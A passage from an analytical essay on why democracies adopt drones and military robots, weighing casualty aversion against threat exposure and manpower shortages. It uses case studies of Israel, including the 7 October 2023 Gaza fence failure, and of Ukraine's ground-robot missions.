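Policy in the three countries differed much more than opinion did. Germany had reconnaissance drones but argued for years over whether to arm them. German soldiers told parliamentary hearings that without armed drones they could only watch attacks on their camps. The argument that armed drones would protect soldiers won wide support in parliament, but the Social Democrats still objected in 2020, and the army went without them for the time being. Italy got US approval to arm its drones in 2015 but had carried out no lethal strikes. Poland planned only for unarmed drones in 2015 but ordered 24 armed Bayraktar TB2s from Turkey in 2021. Alparone and colleagues link Poland's urgency to Russia's annexation of Crimea and later its full invasion of Ukraine. All three countries are democracies, so casualty aversion among voters explains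 little of this difference, and the threat from Russia explains Poland's purchases better.

### Avoiding casualties without machines

Casualty-averse leaders have alternatives to autonomous systems. Sauer and Schörnig describe two that democracies use: hiring private military companies, whose dead attract less attention, and combining air strikes with ground fighting by local allies. They think both have had mixed results and that governments prefer technology. But that technology can be a cruise missile or a crewed aircraft that flies high enough to be safe, as NATO's did over the former Yugoslavia.

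A state can also change which of its soldiers it puts in danger. According to a summary quoted in Moore's *Civilian Casualties, Democracy & Wealthy Countries*, Yagil Levy argues in his book on Israel that the state once risked soldiers from privileged classes more than other soldiers, and gradually reversed this as the public became more sensitive to losses. Such a change might reduce objections from influential families without saving any lives.

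Western support for Ukraine is another example. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) notes that in three years the West had sent every type of aid except ground forces. It also doubts that machines can replace large numbers of soldiers, because even advanced air and naval power leaves a gap on the ground that only many foot soldiers can fill. If that is right, a casualty-averse government that needs to hold territory will find unmanned systems a poor substitute for troops, and may prefer not to fight at all. Casualty aversion thus predicts that a state will expose fewer of its own soldiers, but that it will turn to machines only if it still wants to fight and the alternatives are worse.

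Unmanned systems may in turn make a state more willing to fight. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress to authorise the air campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground forces were involved and no American lives were at risk. Sauer and Schörnig cite this as evidence that removing soldiers from danger lowers the threshold for war. Crewed aircraft flew most of the strikes in Libya, so the administration's argument did not depend on drones. But if a government learns that it can fight more freely when nobody on its side is likely to die, it has a reason to buy more drones later, even if voters have not asked for them.

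### Who wanted the first drones

The first states to develop a weapon may have had different motives from those that buy it once it works. Weiss (2017), in *How to become a first mover?*, studied drone development using process tracing, which follows a sequence of decisions to check whether each proposed cause influenced them. Weiss argues that security threats first created interest in drones, and that success then depended on the capacity to build them. Casualty aversion, by contrast, can hardly be verified as a trigger.

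Weiss's finding is some of the strongest evidence against the democratic argument, but it is difficult to tell from archives whether threats or concern about casualties drove a decision. A general who asks for a drone because missiles keep shooting down reconnaissance aircraft may be thinking of the pilots, the cost of the aircraft or the lost photographs. The record might show only that enemy air defences had improved. The finding also concerns invention rather than later adoption. A country that bought its first drone thirty years later, with no engineers of its own to persuade, could have done so mainly to protect its soldiers.

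Defenders of the casualty explanation can reply that it rests mainly on what officials believe the public will tolerate, rather than on public opinion itself. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald trace American purchases of unmanned weapons to two beliefs (summarised in Coventry's 2026 review of the same title). One is that military technology advances in leaps and whoever moves first wins. The other is that the public will not accept losses, so the armed forces must take people off the battlefield. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly writes that these beliefs "dwarf all others" in the book's account of drones.

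This reply deals well with the survey evidence. A belief about voters can influence a budget even if it is wrong, so small effects among Italians and Germans do not refute the explanation. The reply also fits the definition of casualty aversion as the weight leaders give to losses. But it makes the explanation harder to test. An official who wants a drone because of a belief in military revolutions will still tell Congress that it saves lives, because nobody objects to saving lives. If both beliefs favour the same purchase, we cannot tell from the purchase which one mattered.

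A better test is whether armed services accept unmanned systems that would protect their own people when they have other reasons to refuse. In the United States they often did not. *Reluctant innovators?*, a study of how the country became a drone power, finds that the Air Force and naval aviation, both run by pilots, never gave drones priority over crewed aircraft of their own accord. Pilots were thus among those who resisted drones, even though drones would have kept them out of danger. Politicians could not compel the services to embrace the technology because they lacked the expertise to judge its potential. An analysis from the Hoover Institution concludes that the services' identities were perhaps the greatest determinant of which unmanned technologies succeeded.

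A manufacturer can keep an existing programme going for reasons unrelated to anyone's safety. In the roundtable on Caverley's book, Christopher Coyne gives the example of one version of the Global Hawk surveillance drone. It had operating flaws, and some in the Air Force suggested ending it, but Northrop Grumman used lobbyists and political connections to keep it in production.

The reply therefore supports only a weaker form of the casualty explanation. Officials' fear of losses probably helped to justify American drone programmes and made leaders more willing to use drones, but for decades it was too weak to overcome the preferences of the military services that had to buy them.

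### Britain, Israel and Australia

In *Changing the Calculus of War*, a doctoral thesis at University College Dublin, Bennett (2024) asks why democracies develop and use remotely controlled and autonomous systems. Bennett studies three regional powers (the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia) because the United States has such a large military budget and fights in so many places that it is hard to generalise from. The thesis compares three possible explanations: political and military elites want to avoid casualties, expect economic gains, or want a strategic advantage. The evidence comes from official documents and a survey intended to identify the elites' motives.

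Bennett finds that casualty aversion fits the British and Israeli cases, while Australian elites were probably influenced more by the search for strategic advantage. This supports the claim that casualty aversion influences elites, including those outside the United States. The British and Israeli cases are also consistent with the order in which states began to use armed drones. Alparone and colleagues date the first use to 2001 for the United States, 2004 for Israel and 2008 for Britain, which was then fighting in Afghanistan.

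Australia is the most useful of the three cases because it is so similar to Britain. Both are parliamentary democracies with professional armies and close ties to Washington, and both sent troops to Afghanistan. If democracy alone made casualty aversion the main motive, it should have been the main motive in Australia too. One possible reason for the difference is that Britain lost more than 450 service members in Afghanistan and Australia about 40, so British leaders had to answer for far more deaths. Australia also has a small force and a very large area to watch, which gives it a reason to want unmanned aircraft and submarines even if they don't reduce casualties. With only three countries, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

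The thesis is a limited test of the whole democratic argument. It includes no autocracy, so it cannot show that democracies adopt earlier or for different reasons. Its documents and surveys record only the motives that officials are willing to give. Casualty aversion and strategic advantage also overlap as explanations, because a country that can fight without losing soldiers has a strategic advantage over one that cannot. An official might describe the same drone in terms of either.

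### Which tasks casualty aversion hands over

Casualty aversion may affect which tasks an army gives to machines even if it did not lead the army to buy them. A government that fears losses would probably start with the most dangerous work. Sauer and Schörnig list scouting ahead of the troops, bomb disposal and attacks on enemy air defences as examples. A government that is mainly short of people would probably start with work that occupies many soldiers, even if it is safe, such as guarding a quiet border or running a warehouse. The tasks a country chooses are therefore better evidence of its motive than the number of machines it owns.

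Delegating decisions to the machine is a further step, and casualty aversion favours it only in some places. The operator of a large drone may sit thousands of kilometres from the target. Software that replaces that operator saves a salary but hardly any risk. Operators of small drones and ground robots often work within reach of enemy fire. With the earlier invented figure of a 0.5% monthly chance of loss, and V at the $11.8 million that economists have recommended to the Pentagon, each operator adds

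0.005 × 11,800,000 = $59,000

a month in expected losses. Cutting the team from four to one would save $177,000, against $7,500 if V were $500,000. A rich country that places a very high value on its soldiers would thus have good reason to pay for autonomy in short-range machines, and little reason of this kind to pay for it in long-range ones.

Sauer and Schörnig argue that the wish to protect soldiers leads to remotely controlled systems, and that the speed of combat then leads to autonomous ones, because a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that does not. The pressure to act faster would apply to autocracies as much as to democracies, so a democracy could adopt drones early and still have no lead in delegating decisions to machines.

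Concern for civilians may even slow delegation in democracies. In two further versions of their news report, Alparone and colleagues repeated the promise that no personnel would be at risk but added a warning. One version said that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and the other said that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. The warnings reduced support by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, roughly twice the preference for drones over paratroopers. In four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, Johns and Davies likewise found that support for force was consistently lower when more foreign civilians died. A government that listens to such voters would let software fly a drone but have a person choose the target.

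It is uncertain how long that restraint would last in a war with heavy losses. Sauer and Schörnig cite research showing that democracies spare enemy civilians only as long as they are winning and can keep their own losses low. The survey respondents who worried about civilians had just read that their own soldiers would be safe, so they did not have to weigh civilian lives against their soldiers' lives. If keeping a person in charge began to get soldiers killed, the same public might accept more delegation to machines.

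Waiting for a human command can already get people killed in one kind of task, defence against incoming missiles. The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships, can fire without a human command because a sailor would react too slowly to save the crew. Remote control would not protect the crew, since they are aboard the ship under attack. Casualty aversion should therefore favour full delegation first in defences against missiles and drones, where the target is usually a machine and the lives at risk are those of the state's own people.

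## Israel as a case where several conditions coincide

Israel has relied on automatic defences of this kind since 2011. It was also among the first countries to use reconnaissance drones in battle, to build loitering munitions (flying bombs like the Harpy) and to put armed robots on a border. This makes it the standard example of early adoption, but the cause is hard to identify. Its elites want to avoid casualties, as Bennett found, its army is small and its enemies are close. Any of these three conditions could explain why it adopted a particular system.

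Demographic decline cannot explain Israel's early adoption of unmanned systems. Israeli women have about 2.9 children each, roughly twice the average for rich countries. Annual births have risen from about 148,000 in 2006 to around 180,000 now, so the number of people reaching military age should keep rising into the 2040s. A country can therefore adopt these systems early without an ageing population, though ageing may still speed adoption elsewhere.

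### From the 1973 war to the Harpy

Israel's interest in drones began a few years before the war of October 1973, the usual starting point for accounts of it. In 1969 Israeli intelligence officers flew model aeroplanes with cameras over Egyptian positions on the Suez Canal, where anti-aircraft fire endangered crewed flights, and the air force bought American Firebee drones before the war. In the war itself, Israel lost about a hundred aircraft, roughly a quarter of its combat fleet, in under three weeks, many of them to Egyptian and Syrian missiles. Afterwards, Israeli companies developed the Scout and the Mastiff, small drones that could send back live television pictures.

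Israel's unmanned aircraft proved effective in June 1982. Drones located Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, and decoys tricked the crews into switching on their radars. Israeli forces then destroyed most of the 19 batteries within hours, with almost no losses of their own.

The losses of 1973 raised several terms of the cost formula at once. The chance of losing a pilot, p, rose. Fighter pilots also take years to train and a small country has few of them, so w was high even though Israel had no general shortage of soldiers. But without the missiles, p would have stayed low and crewed aircraft could have kept taking the photographs. This fits Weiss's finding that threats first created interest in drones.

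Israel applied the same reasoning to attack with the Harpy. Missile crews may switch on their radars only briefly, so a pilot who waits for the signal has to stay within range of the missiles. The Harpy can wait there with nobody aboard and strike the radar before the crew switches it off. Neither advantage depends on how many soldiers Israel can recruit.

### Defences too fast for people

In the 2006 Lebanon war, Hezbollah fired around 4,000 rockets into northern Israel, killing more than 40 civilians, and its anti-tank missiles killed soldiers inside armoured vehicles. Israel's two main responses, Iron Dome and Trophy, both made their first combat interceptions in 2011. Iron Dome tracks a rocket by radar, predicts where it will land and engages it only if it threatens a populated area or something else worth protecting. A crew supervises and can withhold fire, but towns next to Gaza get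 about 15 seconds' warning, so the crew depends on the software to determine which rockets to intercept. Trophy, which protects tanks, detects an incoming missile and destroys it close to the vehicle without waiting for anyone inside to react.

Iron Dome mainly protects civilians, so fear of losing soldiers cannot be the main reason for adopting it. Trophy does protect soldiers, but the crew must delegate the decision to fire because the incoming missile is too fast.

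The army is now extending this protection to its engineering vehicles. According to Walla's *32 דחפורים הושמדו במלחמה* (2026), it lost 32 bulldozers in the war and will equip such vehicles with a system that intercepts missiles in the air. The system, Iron Fist, makes it safer to keep a driver aboard, so a government that fears casualties can use it instead of removing the driver, but it does not ease a shortage of drivers.

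### How the Gaza fence replaced soldiers

Machines took over soldiers' work on the Gaza border. In 1994, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin replaced an older fence there with a barrier full of cameras and sensors. New Lines Magazine's *How changes in the Israeli military led to the failure* links the new barrier to a policy of separating Israelis from Palestinians, which has little to do with any of the four conditions.

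Soldiers' safety became a more obvious motive later. Patrols along the Gaza fence risked ambushes and kidnapping, and in 2006 Hamas captured a soldier, Gilad Shalit, in a cross-border raid. By the end of that decade the army was using remotely operated guns and an unmanned patrol vehicle called the Guardium along the fence. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a camera and machine gun near Nahal Oz that soldiers controlled from an observation room a couple of miles away.

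In 2021 Israel completed a much stronger barrier, about 65 kilometres long, after three years of work. The Algemeiner's *Hamas Massacre and Gaza War Shows Technological Superiority Can’t Bring Peace* (2023) puts the cost at 3.5 billion shekels and lists underground sensors, cameras covering the whole area and remote-controlled weapons.

The army's own inquiry found that confidence in the barrier led to a reduction in troops, Ynetnews reported. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that the army cut the units in the area and replaced them with cameras and other electronic equipment. The army had already reduced the guard on border villages after the 2014 Gaza war.

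Governments and finance ministers favoured a "small and smart army" partly because they wanted to cut the defence budget, according to *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers* (Yehoshua, 2026). On the eve of the attack, the Gaza Division had four battalions, or one for every 16 kilometres of barrier.

### What failed on 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked at 6:29 a.m. under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. About 5,500 attackers entered Israel, most of them through 114 breaches in the fence, according to the army figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The breaches were 570 metres apart on average. The Gaza Division was "effectively defeated for several hours", in the words of the army report quoted in BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*.

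Hamas attacked the equipment along the Gaza fence first. Its drones bombed communication towers, surveillance centres and remotely operated guns while snipers shot out cameras, according to the early official assessments summarised in The Australian Jewish News' *Gaza fence limitations*. An analysis from the Middle East Institute points out that Hamas could also destroy the remotely operated guns from a distance. It did not have to fight its way to a guard post first.

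A border guard watches the fence and fights whoever comes through it. On the Gaza border, cameras took over most of the watching and the guns could stop a few intruders, but the army removed people who could have done both jobs. The cost formula assumes that the machine does the work as well as the people it replaces. That assumption was roughly true on an ordinary day but badly wrong in a mass attack.

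The machines also failed together. An attacker has to deal with the soldiers at each of 40 guard posts, but four drones may be enough to disable 40 cameras and guns that depend on four communication towers. Greater autonomy would have solved only part of this problem. A gun that could fire without an operator would have kept working after the link failed, but a drone could still have bombed it, and the army would have had to trust it to fire near Israeli villages.

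Other failures besides the fence contributed. Military intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022, border guards did not act on an urgent alert that morning, and the army had moved forces to the West Bank. According to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), the army says it designed the barrier to control mass protests and stop smaller infiltrations. DW reports that the army concluded after the 2021 war with Hamas that the underground barrier had cut infiltration to a minimum. Planners seem to have treated this as evidence that the border needed fewer troops, although it was little guide to how the defenses would perform in a mass attack above ground.

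Sensors can reduce the number of people who watch a border, but the army still needs enough soldiers nearby to fight when the sensors fail. Any estimate of the labour saved has to subtract those soldiers, and the same is true of South Korea's planned border sensors.

### A shortage of soldiers in a growing army

After the attack the army put soldiers back on the borders. Yehoshua reports that 16 battalions now hold the Gaza border and positions inside Gaza, up from four, and that the force on the Lebanese border has grown from four battalions to 15. The army also added two brigades on the Syrian border and created a new division for the Jordan Valley.

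The number of posts has therefore risen faster than the number of people to fill them. In August 2026 the army said it was short of about 12,000 soldiers, including some 7,500 combat troops, even though its combat forces had grown considerably since 2023. In November The Jerusalem Post's *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis* put the shortage at about 15,000, while Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF needs 12,000 more soldiers as political compromises threaten Haredi recruitment efforts*, gave the lower figure.

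Reservists have filled much of the gap. The army needs 8,000 of them a day, according to Yehoshua (2026) in *IDF warns 8,000 reservists a day needed as conscription law stalls*, and has recalled combat soldiers who finished their compulsory service only months ago. Some reservists are self-employed, and their businesses are collapsing. Ben Kimon (2026), in *'Nobody at the top really cares'*, reports that soldiers are openly saying they will not come for the next round.

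The shortage has more to do with law and politics than with births. For decades, ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) men who studied religious texts full time were exempt from service. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the exemption had no legal basis. The usual estimate is that about 80,000 of these men are of draft age and have not enlisted. Drafting about one in six of them would close a gap of 12,000, if they were fit and served where the army needed them. But governing coalitions have often depended on ultra-Orthodox parties. In July 2026 the authorities called off arrests of draft evaders, and the army warned parliament that its combat force was nearing breaking point. The army expects about 4,800 ultra-Orthodox recruits this year, only a fraction of whom will join combat units.

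The size of the army also depends on how long conscripts serve. In 2024 the government planned to keep male conscripts for 36 months, but without a new law the term was due to fall to 30. With the same yearly intake, a 36-month term would put 20% more of them in uniform than a 30-month term. Commanders told Ben Kimon that the army could lose five battalions without a longer term.

Israel therefore has ways to ease its shortage of soldiers that need no new technology. They are inexpensive but would lose politicians votes, so autonomous systems might appeal to those who cannot agree on whom to draft.

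### Did robot orders rise with the shortage?

Spending on new military technology has risen. The Defence Ministry's orders to start-ups were about $330 million in the first half of 2026, double the total for the same period of 2025, according to Israel National News' *Israel doubles defense-tech orders amid wartime buildup* (2026). That total covers much more than robots. The shortage did not double, since the army had already put it at about 12,000 in 2025. Orders may lag behind needs, but the figures do not show that the two moved together.

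The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir holds meeting with General Staff Forum on building IDF* reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, discussed robotics with his generals at a meeting in August 2026, and that the army's robotics unit received orders to buy more robots. There is no published number for robots alone. Zamir has also bought many crewed armoured vehicles, sped up tank production and set up new reserve brigades. Adding so many vehicles that need crews makes it unlikely that the army is trying to replace people with machines.

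In September Zamir signed an order creating a new branch for unmanned vehicles, robots and AI. The branch is meant to speed up their development and use on land, at sea and in the air, and Zamir said its machines would increase activity on the battlefield and save lives, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ЦАХАЛ создает войска искусственного интеллекта и роботов* (2026). The army planned a launch ceremony for Hanukkah, in December, and on 2 December Zamir was still describing efforts to set up the branch, according to Sky News Arabia.

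The Israeli army's use of robots is better documented than its orders for them. Before the assault on Gaza City in September 2025, officers told The Jerusalem Post that the army had tripled its use of old M113 armoured carriers packed with explosives, which soldiers can detonate remotely. Witnesses saw hundreds of them moving towards Gaza. Israel National News reported that the army was using dozens a day and had destroyed hundreds of buildings with them. It also reported an army estimate that the carriers had neutralised thousands of explosive devices. Israel was already phasing out the M113, so losing one cost the army little beyond the conversion and the explosives. P in the formula was therefore low, and even a modest reduction in deaths would justify using up hundreds of carriers.

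The army uses these machines for dangerous work rather than for work that occupies many people. The Panda, an unmanned version of the D9 armoured bulldozer, clears routes and builds earth barriers. Shahaf (2026), in *Meet Panda, IDF's driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire*, says the aim is to expose machines to mines and anti-tank fire before soldiers. In November 2026 Zamir gave the same reason for sending robots ahead of troops fighting Hezbollah, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, but the choice of tasks supports this one. On the borders, where machines could free the most soldiers, the army has added battalions instead, partly because of distrust of the fence after 7 October.

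Two projects fit the shortage better. Soldiers have used unmanned M113s for supply runs, as Globes' *Israel deploying unmanned M113 APCs in Gaza Strip* reports, and the army is developing more supply robots. In July 2026 the Defence Ministry chose two start-ups, Kela and EyeSatop, to build software for controlling groups of attack drones, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Названы победители тендера по созданию систем управления роями ударных дронов для ЦАХАЛа* (2026). Such software could reduce the number of operators needed per drone. The Panda's developers also want one operator to control a whole fleet. The Panda can already carry out set tasks by itself, but an official of its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), spoke mainly of remote control, with some obstacle avoidance, when he described its work in Gaza in 2024.

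### Separating the causes by timing

| System | First use or expansion | Danger or need | Relation to the shortage after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones | 1970s; major battle in 1982 | Missiles shooting down crewed aircraft | Decades earlier |
| Harpy | Early 1990s | Radars of missile batteries | Decades earlier |
| Remote guns and patrol robots at Gaza | Late 2000s | Ambushes; later, budget cuts | About 15 years earlier |
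| Iron Dome and Trophy | 2011 | Rockets and missiles too fast for people | 12 years earlier |
| Unmanned carriers and bulldozers | Carrier tests in 2013; mass use from 2024 | Mines, booby traps and anti-tank fire | Developed before, expanded during |
| Control software for groups of drones | Tender decided in 2026 | Many drones, few operators | During |

The shortage came too late to explain most of these systems. It could have caused only the recent expansion, which greater danger to soldiers explains well without it. *Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza may have been remote-controlled bombs* (Tollast, 2024) shows that the army was testing an unmanned M113 in 2013. The next year an anti-tank missile hit a crewed M113 in Gaza, which shocked the public. But unmanned carriers reached mass use only a decade later, after Israel had sent large ground forces back into Gaza. Israel's leaders had placed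 a high value on soldiers' lives all along, but that value had a larger effect on their decisions once p, the danger, increased.

Israel adopted both the camera drones of the later 1970s and Trophy after heavy losses. These cases don't distinguish the effect of casualty aversion from that of threat exposure, because the same enemy weapons produce both. Iron Dome is the best case for telling them apart, since it mostly protects civilians. On the whole, threat exposure was the main influence on when Israel adopted a system, and casualty aversion helped determine which tasks it gave to machines.

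### The export industry as a rival explanation

Israel might also have adopted early because it had companies with drones to sell, and an army that uses a product in battle helps its maker sell it. *Kill Empowerment*, an article on the spread of armed drones, cites a 2017 estimate that Israel accounted for over 60% of international drone transfers in three decades, and counts more than 50 countries as Israel's customers. At an army trade show in Washington, IAI released a video of its unmanned carriers and bulldozers at work, apparently in Gaza, Lappin reports in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*. The Defence Ministry lists higher exports among its aims, and its director general describes the start-ups' products as "combat-proven".

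The industry also has unusually many engineers, many of whom have served in the army and know what soldiers need. CTech's *Robots of war* describes almost two decades of research, trial and error before the Gaza war made ground robots routine. Without that work, Israel could not have expanded their use so quickly after October 2023. A country facing the same threat without such an industry would have had to wait for a foreign supplier.

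But the order of events suggests that adoption at first led to exports, rather than the reverse. The large foreign market for Israeli drones developed after their success in 1982, and by then Israel had wanted drones for its own wars for more than a decade. Export sales can't explain the exploding M113s either. The army's own technology and logistics directorate devised them from vehicles due for retirement, and a worn-out carrier that can be used only once would probably attract few foreign buyers.

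Exports probably matter more for expensive products such as the Panda, which IAI can fit to other vehicles and offer abroad. An Israeli order for such a product may serve the army and the company equally well, so the order alone doesn't show whose interests came first. The army is also losing engineers and programmers to better civilian offers, according to the Jerusalem Post, so its manpower shortage may slow some of the projects that could reduce that shortage.

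## Wartime manpower shortage in Ukraine

Ukraine is a better test than Israel of whether a shortage of soldiers leads an army to use machines. Its shortage is far larger and was serious well before ground robots came into mass use, so it could have been a cause. But Russian drones were making the front more dangerous at the same time, and that may also have led Ukraine to use robots. The cost formula separates the labour a machine saves from the losses it avoids, and Ukraine's robots might be valuable mainly for one or the other.

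### How short of soldiers Ukraine is

Ukraine began the war with the advantage in numbers. It had mobilised up to 700,000 men by midsummer 2022, according to RFE/RL's *With Desertions, Low Recruitment, Ukraine's Infantry Crisis Deepens*, but Russian recruitment erased that lead in 2023. In 2025 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said about 640,000 Russian troops were on Ukrainian territory. The Warsaw research institute OSW estimated that no more than 300,000 Ukrainians were at the front.

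That is a ratio of slightly more than two to one, but the figures cover different groups. The Russian figure presumably includes drivers, cooks and staff far from the fighting, while the Ukrainian figure leaves out most of an army that officially has over a million members. Comparable figures would probably be closer.

Unit strength is better evidence of the shortage. Officials say the average brigade is at 40–60% of its authorised strength, according to OSW's *Ukraine's mobilisation crisis* (2026). Soldiers say the number on the front line is no more than 20–30% of the authorised figure. One officer told RFE/RL that at most 12 fighters were holding sections 5 to 10 kilometres wide.

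Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without permission, two-thirds of the number that OSW estimated to be at the front. Another 2 million men had avoided registering for the draft. Prosecutors had opened 255,000 cases of unauthorised absence and 56,200 of desertion by November 2025. However, some soldiers account for several cases, and others left their unit just to join a better one. More than 80% of desertions happen during initial training.

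Ukraine drafts men from the age of 25. Parliament voted to lower the age from 27, but President Volodymyr Zelensky took ten months to sign the law, and he has resisted lowering it further. Young voters are an important part of his support. There are also only about 1.5 million Ukrainians aged 20 to 24, because births fell to their lowest pre-invasion level in the early 2000s. A programme of one-year contracts for volunteers aged 18 to 24 reportedly attracted only several hundred people. Soldiers told OSW that about 800,000 people between 18 and 25 could still be mobilised.

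As in Israel, the government could reduce the shortage by changing the law but has chosen not to. Demographic decline makes changing it a harder choice in Ukraine, because heavy losses in such a small age group would also reduce the number of future parents.

### Twelve months of robot missions

The Defence Ministry publishes monthly totals from Delta, the software that Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information. The first two figures below come from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). The rest are the ministry's, taken from its *Robots at work* (2026) up to August and from the news outlet 24 Kanal for September and October.

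| Month | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| December 2025 | 5,251 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| February 2026 | 7,960 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| April 2026 | 11,028 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| June 2026 | 16,664 |
| July 2026 | 19,940 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| September 2026 | 28,491 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The number of missions per month grew almost elevenfold in eleven months. In October, missions averaged about 1,000 a day, or roughly one for every kilometre of the front.

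Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Units earn e-points for logging successful missions and can spend them on drones and other equipment (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*), so they have a good reason to log every run. But they earn nothing when a Russian drone destroys a robot on the way out, so the series probably understates how often units send robots out.

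Published counts of robot missions in April 2026 disagree. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes Fedorov as saying that robots carried out more than 7,000 missions that month. Hubina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month* that Fedorov gave the same figure in February when describing January, so CEPA has probably attached it to the wrong month.

The other two April counts are official totals of supply and evacuation missions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 35,200 enemy personnel losses in April* (2026) gave 10,281, which the ministry later raised to 11,028. The first count probably left out two days, because 10,281 is almost exactly 28 times the daily average of 367 missions given in the same announcement. Over 30 days, that average comes to 11,010, close to the later total.

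Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 robots in the first seven months of 2026, nearly double the total for 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). Zelensky had given a higher figure months earlier, saying on 27 April that the state had already contracted 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *After Drones, Ukraine Orders 50,000 Ground Robots to Reshape the Battlefield* (2026). Fedorov's target for the first half of the year was also 25,000, so Zelensky may have been describing a plan as if it were complete.

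Ukraine's target for 2026 is at least 50,000 ground robots. If the state had ordered 22,000 by the end of July, it had averaged about 3,100 a month and would need to order 5,600 a month for the rest of the year. Ihor Shmyryov, who runs the ground robot department at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, expected Ukraine to meet the target easily.

### What the robots do

The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, according to Farrell. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. The official totals don't separate supply from evacuation, but National Guard figures give a rough idea of the proportions. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026) reports that the Guard's drones and ground robots together delivered almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuated 499 soldiers, some of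 them dead. A ground robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms. At 250 kilograms a load, 6,200 tonnes is about 25,000 deliveries, or 50 for each person evacuated. Aerial drones usually carry less, so the real number was probably higher.

Robots have taken over most of the supply work in some places. A colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said robots handle 70% of his brigade's front-line logistics. Around Pokrovsk, the share reached 90% in late 2025, according to a BBC report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026).

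Attacks are a small part of the total. A representative of the Ukrainian forces told Janes (2026) that unmanned aircraft carried out more than 70% of successful assault missions and ground robots only "a very small portion". Even NC13, the specialist strike robot unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, counts just over 60 assaults and special operations in nine months, plus 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines, according to *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). That is about 18 a month, at a time when the whole army was running tens of thousands of missions.

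### One robot on the defensive, 28 on the attack

In the best-known combat mission, a single robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days, according to the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, which reported the mission in late 2025. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, said no soldiers were at the position. UNITED24 Media identifies the robot as a Droid TW 12.7 and the position as a key road intersection that Russian troops attacked repeatedly. The account comes from the unit that carried out the mission and the company that built the robot, and both benefit from the publicity.

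Even if every detail is right, the mission probably reduced danger more than it reduced labour. The robot was remotely controlled, so it needed an operator ready to fire at any hour, which takes at least three people working eight-hour shifts. Other crews flew drones to watch the area. The robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all, and each time either it left its post or someone went out to it. It may have occupied as many people as the handful of infantrymen who could have held the same position. But an engineer at its maker, DevDroid, told CEPA that an operator could sit 50 kilometres away. In the formula, m was about as large as n, while q was far smaller than p.

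The largest known robot attack came a year later and apparently failed. Russian Telegram channels reported in early November 2026 that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in Donetsk region. According to the Russian account in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two robots had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. The channels said Russian forces had repelled the attack, and 24 Kanal reported that they did so with FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won.

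No Ukrainian infantry took part, so nobody on the Ukrainian side died in the assault, but nobody was there to occupy the trenches if it had succeeded. DevDroid charges about $30,000 for an unarmed robot and $50,000 for one with a machine gun. At those prices, losing the whole force would have cost

20 × 50,000 + 8 × 30,000 = $1.24 million.

Zinkevych says that his unit sends two explosive robots where it would otherwise need up to eight soldiers. If the same ratio held near Lyman, the 28 robots replaced up to 112 soldiers, at a cost of about $11,000 per soldier replaced. If each soldier lost is valued at $50,000 (V), a failed mission with robots would cost less than a failed mission with soldiers if more than 22% of the soldiers would have been lost. With V at $500,000, the threshold falls to about 2%.

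In February 2026, near Kupiansk, robots and drones cleared a Russian strongpoint without Ukrainian soldiers entering the battlefield. 24 Kanal called this the first assault in history to use only robots, but CEPA describes one from December 2024 that used only ground robots and drones. Ukrainian units tend to publicise attacks that succeeded, and Russian channels tend to publicise attacks that failed, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how often robot assaults succeed.

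### How much the machines do by themselves

Most Ukrainian ground robots are remotely controlled. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says they increasingly have some autonomous functions, but for narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. Driving autonomously across a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. An onboard computer that can handle it makes the robot more expensive, and a robot that relies on a computer elsewhere still needs a radio link. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming but limits the robot's range, and shrapnel can cut it.

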